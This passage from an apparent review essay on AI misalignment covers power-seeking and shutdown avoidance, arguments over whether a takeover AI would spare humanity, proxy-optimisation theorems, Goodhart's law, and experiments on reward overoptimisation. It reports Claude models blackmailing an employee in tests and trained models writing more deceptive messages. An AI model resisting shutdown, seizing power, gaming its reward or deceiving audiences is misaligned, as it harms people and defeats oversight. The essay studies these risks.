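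Clark replies that even if a system's goals are not drawn at random, shutdown hinders any goal that takes time to reach if it comes before the system has finished. Clark concedes, however, that knowing the direction of an incentive without knowing its size is not enough to make a prediction. Philosophers also dispute the bias that Gallow finds most plausible. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

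### How much power is worth seeking

Money would help most people to achieve their goals, but few of them would rob a bank for it, even if they could get away with it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this example to separate three claims:

- **Goal realisation:** some means, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents would probably pursue those means.
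- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that writers often defend goal realisation when the case for catastrophe needs catastrophic goal pursuit. A bank robber has to care very little about the law and other people's welfare, and a system that seized the world would have to care even less. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the claim of goal realisation has a gap, because Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

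An informal way to close the gap is to say that developers will probably build misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals that people don't want. Thorstad agrees that mild misalignment is likely, such as a system caring slightly too much about green tea. But the argument requires a system that puts far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or values something else so highly that it outweighs everything. Thorstad doubts that the known ways training goes wrong would produce such a system. Russell once imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

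That answer is decent evidence that a language model won't misunderstand the request as Russell's machine does, but weak evidence of how it would act as an agent, since the Claude models that blackmailed an employee in Anthropic's tests could also recognise blackmail.

Thorstad then turns to Turner's theorem, which suggests that agents will tend to avoid shutdown. This mainly helps predict how a system already trying to take over would respond to an attempt to shut it down. It does not explain why the system would be trying to take over. An agent can also preserve its own options without taking away everyone else's.

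He objects with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If the network contains more options than the rest of the world, Turner's reasoning implies that most reward functions favour going there, so the danger has an easy remedy. But if a clever machine would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we can't predict much about which option it will choose from the number of states each one leads to.

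I think the second answer is closer to the truth, and it weakens the theorem as a forecast but leaves the ordinary argument about resources intact. Every state of Dreamland would be equally worthless to a paperclip maximiser, because none contains a paperclip. Power is attractive to it because factories produce more paperclips, however the states are counted. The argument then depends on which objectives systems actually have, which is the subject of Thorstad's last objection. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling those numbers would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one, because his values weren't shuffled at random, and training doesn't shuffle a system's values at random either.

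Tarsney gives instrumental convergence more credit. He describes an agent's power as the set of probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger position extends the smaller one in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger one and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because an agent that stays on can usually still choose to do nothing.

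Tarsney doubts that the idea predicts much, however, because most real choices involve trade-offs. His proof compares two positions. With ten possible outcomes, the first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance and leaves the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first position, because it is then certain to get an outcome it is happy with, compared with a chance of about 92% in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%.

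The trade-offs disappear near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because an agent with that power could do anything it could do from any other position. An agent with a good chance of gaining it would be tempted to try whatever its goals, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would sacrifice too much. Agents in a world of many powerful rivals would have much less reason to try. Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If four friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggest, all four have complete power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, as would probably be the case between an indifferent system and people.

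### The price of sparing people

Even a system with near-absolute power might leave Earth alone because it would lose so little. The calculation is simple. Earth blocks sunlight over a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is its radius, and at Earth's distance *d* the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth's share is therefore

*R*²/(4*d*²) = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)²/(4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

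or about one part in 2.2 billion. A system that enclosed the Sun could leave a hole for Earth and keep practically everything.

Yudkowsky answers with a comparison to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to a $170 billion fortune, is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. He could easily pay, but he would still have to want to. Sunlight may also be the smaller part of what a system would give up by sparing people. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that mass is useful for making computers. To spare people, a system that had a use for the matter as well as the light would have to leave the Sun intact or keep them alive some other way.

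Christiano thinks Soares's argument leaves out the decisive question of whether the system would care about people even a tiny amount. He guesses that killing everyone would increase the system's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping Earth habitable might delay the system's expansion by about a month. Because the system would give up so little by sparing people, almost any preference about human survival, for or against, would determine what it did. He notes that humanity would readily spend more than a trillionth of its income (about $100 a year) on many things, including helping aliens and respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in.

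The formula from the beginning of this discussion, score = objective + *w* × human welfare, shows how much the two sides agree. Let the objective and human welfare each run from 0 to 1, and suppose that sparing Earth lowers the objective by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and raises welfare from 0 to 1. The system then spares people if *w* is greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. When *w* is exactly zero, the system won't spare people if doing so lowers the objective at all. Soares and Yudkowsky are therefore right about a perfectly indifferent system, and Christiano is right that very slight concern could be enough for a system to spare people.

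Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how likely an AI is to have that slight concern for humans. Yudkowsky remarks that if Arnault spent his fortune on random $77 projects, he would run out of money before funding three billion of them, and far more projects than that are possible. A small random preference would therefore probably not be for human welfare. Christiano answers that humanity isn't a random candidate for an AI's concern, because humans created the AI and it has interacted with them. He adds that preferences form in messy ways, and that he knows of no plausible account on which an AI would reliably end up with no concern for humans at all. Observations of models trained on human writing support Christiano on this point, but those models are far weaker than the systems in dispute.

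Soares considers it moderately likely that a system would care a little about something resembling people, but worries that it might satisfy that preference with something other than the people who exist. A system that slightly valued human conversation, for example, could build machines that converse better. He thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly in the right way would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He argues that if developers knew how to make a system want to supply that much, people's survival wouldn't depend on the solar system being large.

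Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%, but mostly for reasons other than indifference. AI systems at war with one another might seize resources from people because a lead of a few days could decide the war. A fairly weak system might kill many people during a takeover because it couldn't control them otherwise. Some systems might have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a data centre. He thinks each of these is more likely than a system killing people for their resources because it doesn't care about them at all. Another participant in the discussion first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered this to perhaps 20%. These figures are guesses, unsupported by any experiment or theorem.

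### Whether people could pay their way

People might also survive by trading with the system. Under the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in which Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes its own, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all 60 buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours.

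The example assumes that Sylvania keeps its land and its people. Suppose a system could use the sunlight falling on Earth to make goods worth $77 to it, while people living on the same sunlight could offer it goods worth $10. The system would gain more by taking the sunlight than by trading. The law shows that trading with people is better for the system than ignoring them, but not that it is better than replacing them. Soares expects a capable enough system to stop trading once it can rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner.

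Christiano describes a different kind of bargain. People care about their survival so much that, if they controlled the universe, they would give up far more than a billionth of it to survive in cases where an AI had won instead. They could promise to run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and to reward the ones that behave kindly. A real AI that had won might then spare people in case it was in such a simulation. This requires the AI to take that possibility seriously and to believe that people would keep the promise. Soares finds such outcomes possible but relatively implausible. Still, sparing people would take so small a share of the AI's resources that even a small chance of a reward could make it worthwhile.

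The small share of resources needed to spare people also counts against Soares's claim that killing everyone is the easiest way to prevent a rival. One commenter replied that a superintelligence could assign several AI police officers to every human using far less than a trillionth of its resources. That seems right once a system is secure, but the argument is weaker during a takeover, when people might still win and the system might have little to spare.

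### Horses, cows and protected species

Both sides appeal to how people treat other animals. Soares notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after cars replaced them, because a horse's work no longer paid for its hay. Comparative advantage did not prevent the decline. But many horses remain, largely because some people like them. Cows are still numerous because people can't yet make better meat and milk without them, and Soares expects their numbers to collapse too if laboratories learn to do so.

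Wild animals are a closer comparison, since most of them never worked for anyone. Farms and towns have taken much of their habitat, but people also pay for nature reserves and would pay for more if they were cheaper, which partly supports Christiano. Protecting habitat often means giving up farmland that people badly want. A system that controlled the Sun's whole output would give up very little by sparing Earth, but an early system still competing for land and power stations would face much the same trade-off as a farmer.

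The comparison is weaker as evidence that an AI would care at all. Humans evolved as social animals that raise children, and their affection for horses and pandas probably comes partly from that. An AI's concern for people would have to come from its training. Protection also doesn't always leave animals as they were. Soares suggests that people who cared about nature, and had enough power over it, might remake it to end the suffering of wild animals. Removing the wolves from a forest, for example, would make its deer safer, but the deer would then live in an environment that people had designed.

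## Mathematical models: what happens to values the objective leaves out

The sunlight calculation concerned one resource and one thing people value, their own survival. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a much more general result about systems that optimise an incomplete objective, giving exact conditions under which Russell's remark about unconstrained variables is true. Models like theirs test the second step of the claim, that optimisation sacrifices what the objective omits. They assume a powerful optimiser exists and don't predict whether anyone will build one.

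### The omitted-features theorem

The model describes each state of the world by a list of numerical features. People's true utility increases with every feature. The system maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the features and increases with each of those. Resources are limited, so the features can't all be high at once. A state *s* is possible only if C(*s*) ≤ 0, where the function C increases with every feature. Each feature also has a minimum value.

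The theorem is that if the system settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound. To see why, suppose the haulage firm's software has found the timetable that maximises the number of parcels, but the drivers still get more than the minimum rest.

1. Remove a little of that rest. This frees some working hours, and the parcel count stays the same because the proxy ignores rest.
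2. Use the freed hours for driving. Costs change gradually, so some small amount of extra driving will always fit.
3. The new timetable is possible and delivers more parcels. The old one therefore wasn't the best, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The argument applies to any unmentioned feature and any method of search. But it assumes that keeping each feature takes resources that could otherwise raise the proxy, which excludes features that need no resources or that help to raise the proxy. The theorem also describes only where optimisation ends, not how quickly a system would get there.

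Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

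Suppose none of the four can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards the proxy, the total rises to 20, when all four values are 5, and then falls. The system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero, a total of 14.1. Overoptimisation like this is hard to catch because the designers see good results for the first half of the process.

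### How large the loss can be

Losing every feature the objective leaves out isn't always bad overall, since gains elsewhere may be worth more. In an example from Neth, *x* is happiness, *y* is beauty, and true utility is *x* + *y*, subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither feature below 0. The best possible state has both features at about 3.32 and is worth about 6.64. A system that maximises *x* alone pushes *y* down to 0 and reaches *x* ≈ 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. That is much worse for people than a starting point of (3, 3), worth 6, but slightly better than one of (2, 2), worth 4, even though no beauty remains.

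People end up better off from (2, 2) only because *y* cannot go below 0. The table shows what happens in the same example if *y* can be negative.

| Lowest possible *y* | Final *x* | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Between the last two rows, *y* falls by 90 units while *x* rises by less than a thousandth of a unit. The objective still counts this as an improvement because it includes *x* but not *y*.

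The main theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* generalises this pattern. It relies on a condition called compactness, which sets aside the features' lower bounds and requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and are worth at least that much is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy can make true utility arbitrarily low. More exactly, for any such proxy, any feature it leaves out and any level of utility, optimisation will eventually bring true utility down to that level if the feature's lower bound is low enough.

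Compactness tends to hold when returns diminish, meaning that each extra unit of resources spent on a feature does people less good than the last. It can fail when returns are constant. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and the proxy is *y*. A unit of beauty (*y*) uses the same resources as a unit of happiness (*x*) but always adds twice as much utility, so maximising beauty alone also maximises true utility, even though the proxy omits happiness.

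Neth argues that compactness is too weak to show that a proxy will do harm, because the theorem only covers cases where some lower bound is low enough. The start at (2, 2) satisfies compactness, and people still gain. Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. If nothing can be worse than a certain level, then every state the cost constraint allows is at least that good, including states with *y* at minus a billion, so the set of these states is unbounded. But such a limit doesn't protect anyone, because if we squeeze *x* + *y* into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states, the system still ends in the same corner.

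Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that avoid these problems:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Optimising the proxy then never leads to the best state.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound today, and every possible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than today. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started.

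In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts, while Actual Balance holds if it starts at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). Neth also calculates that maximising *x* leaves people about 2.4 worse off than in the best state. Compared with the starting point, they end up 1.75 worse off when the start is (3, 3) and 0.25 better off when it is (2, 2). The choice of comparison matters when people call a result catastrophic. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare outcomes with no optimisation at all.

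Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it is the claim that losing the feature would be worse than the status quo. But this makes the argument easier to judge, because people can consider one feature at a time. Actual Balance is very hard to deny for breathable air and probably false for the potted plants in the haulage firm's office. A powerful optimiser whose objective omitted air, and which had a use for whatever keeps the air breathable, would be dangerous in a way that one indifferent to potted plants would not.

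### Objectives that mention everything

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that even including everything people care about in the objective may not be enough to prevent catastrophe. In the paper's model, researchers train a system, make sure its values resemble human values by some standard, and then release it to optimise the world. As the system's power grows, it concentrates probability on the states it values most. Its values are "catastrophic" if, as its power grows without limit, expected human value always falls to the lowest level possible in that world.

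The simplest version has a finite number of states, *N*, each rated from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the system and the humans disagree about at most a fraction β of the states. If people consider no state perfect, catastrophic values can meet this standard whenever β is at least 1/*N*, because one wrong state is enough. If people rate *m* states as perfect and use at least three different ratings, the threshold rises to (*m* + 1)/*N*, because the system must also be wrong about all the perfect states.

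The example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Two trains are approaching, and they will crash if both turn.

| Switch settings | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent disagrees with people about only one of the four settings, but this error matters more as the agent becomes more powerful. One of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues consider multiplies each state's initial probability by *e* raised to the power *k* times its value, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger *k* means a stronger optimiser. If all four settings start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at *k* = 0, which is the same as random switching, 31% at *k* = 1, 70% at *k* = 10 and over 99% at *k* = 50.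 With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and the researchers would have to rule out an error in every one.

If the world varies continuously, no standard of this kind is strict enough. Suppose the researchers guarantee that the system's values are within a small tolerance of human values in nearly all the states they might sample. Cross and colleagues take the human value function and add a very thin spike at the worst state, so that the system ranks that state highest. The spike can always be made thin enough to meet the standard.

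The last model from Cross and colleagues again describes states by their features. The system's objective is now a proxy that includes every feature people care about, but it may trade one against another at the wrong rate. A state is efficient if no feature can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the set of possible states is bounded, optimising such a proxy can reduce human value to a given level exactly when some efficient state is worth that little to people. In their example, a restaurant agent's proxy increases with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Serving the greatest possible number of dreadful meals is efficient, so an agent maximising some proxy of this kind would do so.

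The size of the error in the weights matters a good deal. In Neth's happiness and beauty example, optimising the proxy 20*x* + *y* leaves no beauty, even though the proxy includes both features. But optimising 2*x* + *y*, which is also wrong, leads to about (3.74, 2.74), worth 6.47 out of a possible 6.64. The weights have to be out by a factor of 19 before beauty disappears completely, so including a feature with roughly the right weight protects it much better than the theorem alone might suggest.

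The fragility theorems also establish only that catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that they do not show how likely training is to produce one, and that the function with the spike is "not particularly natural". Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over the values that training might produce. They suggest one that favours simple functions, but changing the reference computer that defines simplicity can make the probability of any particular function as large or small as one likes. The orthogonality thesis likewise concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. The theorems do show that, at unlimited power, a proxy's agreement with the true values on most states does not guarantee safety.

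### Goodhart's law

Economists described this problem long before AI researchers did. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

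In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so picking the highest scores also picks candidates whose noise happens to be high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who chooses basketball players by height alone and gets fairly good players but not the best ones. If the goal and the noise follow independent bell curves of the same width around zero, a candidate who scores 4 on the proxy has a true value of 2 on average, so selection still improves the goal, but by less than it raises the proxy.

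Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. Optimisation pushes the world into unfamiliar states, where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings are no longer a good guide to the damage. *Embedded Agency* points out that this kind of failure is hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system becomes more powerful. The spike in the continuous world is an extreme case.

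Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, like a teacher who raises grades by altering them. In adversarial Goodhart, other people with different goals exploit the measure. The usual example is a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. None of the four variants requires hostility, since even the cobra breeders only wanted money.

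### When large scores come from large errors

Whether hard optimisation helps or harms can depend on how common extreme errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error (the gap between the measure and the goal), meaning how quickly the probability of very large errors falls. Human height, for example, has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail. According to the summary in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

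Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply this idea to the training of language models by human feedback. Write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the error. To stop the model from exploiting errors, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour and maximise

E[U] − β × KL

The KL divergence measures how far the new behaviour P has moved from the original behaviour Q. It is the sum of P(*x*) log(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)) over all possible outputs *x*. One might hope that a model that stays close to its original behaviour can't do much harm to V.

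This fails if the errors have a heavy tail. Suppose that under the original behaviour the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*³. The model could produce errors above a million once in 10,000 answers and otherwise behave as before. That would raise the average reward by at least 100, with a KL divergence of only about 0.003. If the errors followed a standard bell curve instead, raising their average by 100 would require a divergence of at least 5,000. With heavy-tailed errors and light-tailed true utility, a model can therefore achieve an enormous reward while staying almost identical to the original and giving answers that are, on average, no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, meaning only that true utility ends up no higher than before training. That is much milder than the worst possible state in the fragility theorems, and neither definition necessarily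 involves deaths.

In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues also describe a favourable case. If the errors and the true utility are independent and both have light tails, and true utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes true utility grow without limit. To see which case applies, they examined two openly available reward models, the models that score answers during training. On 16,000 answers generated by a language model, the scores looked light-tailed. Scores for random text were less clear for one of the reward models. The researchers also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point, at a divergence of about 13.

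Light tails are not enough, however, because real errors are probably not independent of true utility. Suppose a reward model rates excellent and terrible answers exactly but makes random errors on mediocre ones. If those errors are large enough, nearly all the highest scores will go to mediocre answers that the model happens to overrate. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why laboratory experiments have found overoptimisation even though the reward models tested seem to have light tails.

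### Updating the proxy

A fixed proxy eventually fails in these models, so people could keep changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the true utility that people gain per unit of resources spent on it:

(∂U/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂C/∂*s*ᵢ)

They prove that if the proxy consists of the most sensitive features, raising it a little also raises true utility. For example, suppose Neth's world starts with happiness at 4 and beauty at 2, where beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness. A system told to maximise beauty will trade happiness for it, which raises true utility until the two are equal at 3.32. If nobody changes the objective then, the system continues until happiness is 0 and beauty is 4.25.

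The proof assumes that the system gives up an unmentioned feature only when doing so raises the proxy. Without that assumption, the system might destroy a huge amount of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. People must also react faster than the system changes the world, and the system must let them change its objective. Instrumental convergence gives some reason to doubt that a very capable system would allow this.

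Neth objects that calculating sensitivities requires measuring everything people value, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He describes a more modest approach, "chill optimization", in which people only need to notice whether life is getting better or worse, and stop the system if life gets worse. This is a sensible rule for public policy, but harm may appear only after a delay, and people may blame it on something else, or blame the system for a natural disaster.

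### Penalising side effects

A system could also try to leave everything outside its objective unchanged. If it succeeded, any gain in a proxy that correctly valued the features it includes would also be a gain in true utility, since nothing else would have changed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining this restriction with regular updates to the proxy can lead to the best state. In practice, it is difficult to hold constant a long list of features that nobody has written down.

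Researchers have therefore looked for general measures of impact. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two of them. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states harder to reach, which discourages irreversible changes. Attainable utility preservation gives the agent a set of unrelated goals and penalises actions that greatly change how well it could pursue them. An action that affects many of these goals probably also affects something people want, even if nobody has specified it. The paper adds a method that adjusts the penalty as the agent works and guarantees a limit on the rate of violations.

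According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), existing versions of these measures work only in simple environments, such as small grid worlds, because they require the agent to observe the state of its world. An agent on the internet sees only a small part of the world that its actions affect.

### Choosing at random from the best actions

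A quantilizer limits how hard a system optimises. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The system starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

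A *q*-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the original distribution. Suppose that human railway workers would choose the crash setting by mistake once in a million decisions. An agent that wrongly ranks the crash first and always takes its top-ranked action would crash the trains every time. A 0.1-quantilizer with the same wrong ranking would do so at most once in 100,000 decisions. Its expected harm is also at most ten times that of the workers it copies, whatever the proxy leaves out.

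This protection depends on ordinary actions being safe. If people's routine behaviour is already dangerous, a quantilizer may multiply the danger. Small risks also add up over many decisions. Taylor also found that quantilizers behave badly in repeated games.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) made the guarantee more precise. Suppose the proxy never underestimates true performance, and the people who demonstrate a task lose *k* on average through things the proxy ignores. A quantilizer's true performance is then at least its average proxy score minus *k*/*q*. If the proxy can underestimate true performance, copying people or maximising the proxy may have a better guarantee.

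Carey also tried the method in three simple games with deliberately flawed objectives. In one, the proxy rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the system that maximised this proxy leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than full optimisation in all three games. Only the strictest quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players, and only with the robot. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

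Cross and colleagues' theorems concern unlimited optimisation, so they recommend designs that limit it, such as quantilizers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), however, considers such limits unlikely to be cost-effective, because they would make the agent worse at everything, including tasks where the proxy works well. It also describes limiting how far ahead training looks, so that an agent gains nothing from the distant results of a plan. In experiments with language-model agents, combining this with human-style approval of each step prevented them from cheating through a series of steps. It would not remove the incentive to cause harm that benefits the agent within the time limit.

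## Laboratory experiments: systems trained or told to maximise a narrow measure

The omitted-features theorem describes a system that has reached the best possible score. Real training rarely gets that far, so only experiments can show whether the systems people build sacrifice what their objective leaves out. In a typical experiment, researchers choose a feature the reward will ignore, train a system or give it a target, and measure the ignored feature separately.

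### Side effects in small artificial worlds

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) ran an early test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, using worlds no larger than ten squares by ten. In one of them, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses 1 point for each step, but a box blocks the way. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or a longer route by pushing it sideways, which can still be undone. The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, which subtracts another 10 points if the box ends up in a corner and 5 if it ends up against a wall. If the longer route takes two more steps, an agent that chooses it loses 2 more points for steps but avoids the hidden 10-point penalty.

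Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms on the task for a million steps each. Both earned high visible rewards and disregarded whether the box could still move. The researchers explain that an objective that covers only moving a box "might implicitly express indifference towards other aspects of the environment", such as a vase in the way.

Leike and colleagues judge agents by a score the agents cannot see. They defend this against the objection that it is unfair by arguing that designers of real systems will also leave things out of an objective, and will want agents to follow its spirit. They also point out that training doesn't correct a faulty reward. An agent that keeps falling into lava loses reward, so training pushes it to do better, but an agent with a faulty reward has no incentive to fix it.

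The results of *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which used more complex worlds, fit that prediction. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents learned to focus on their goals. After that, the agents improved at the task without becoming safer. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) placed language-model agents in five of the original gridworlds, including the one with the box. The agents received the layout and the rules of movement but no mention of safety, and had to learn from experience which actions were dangerous.

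### True reward that rises and then falls

Researchers can write down the true score in a gridworld, but a language model's true score is what people think of its answers, and asking them at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on these labels as proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check how good the answers really were.

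They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the model's original behaviour, the gold score *R* follows

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls the score back down. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks when choosing the proxy's top-scoring answer from about 150, and all the gains disappear when choosing from about 24 million.

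Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so researchers could optimise against them further before the answers got worse. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, although the researchers compared only two sizes. Penalising the KL divergence worked like stopping early, and did not raise the gold score available at a given divergence.

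Training new proxies on fresh feedback should help more. If developers do this at each of *k* equal stages, the formula predicts a final gold score β*d* log *k* higher, assuming that α and β stay the same at every stage. This is a quantitative counterpart to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep updating the proxy.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. The experiment does not capture any gap between the gold model and what people want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that stronger ones might not follow the same pattern.

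*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but so did a simple quadratic in *d*, so the shape of the curve is better established than its exact equation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao's team never found an explicit law for the amount of preference data.

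### Training models to win over an audience

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of AI systems exploiting their objectives, concludes that language models do this despite their common sense. Unlike gridworld agents, which learn about boxes and vases only from training on their task, language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so they might be expected to respect the purpose behind an objective.

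El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each time, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, but the training signal depended only on the audience.

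GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or misleading claims, and human evaluators validated its checks. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Model and task | Trained model's win rate | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
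| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

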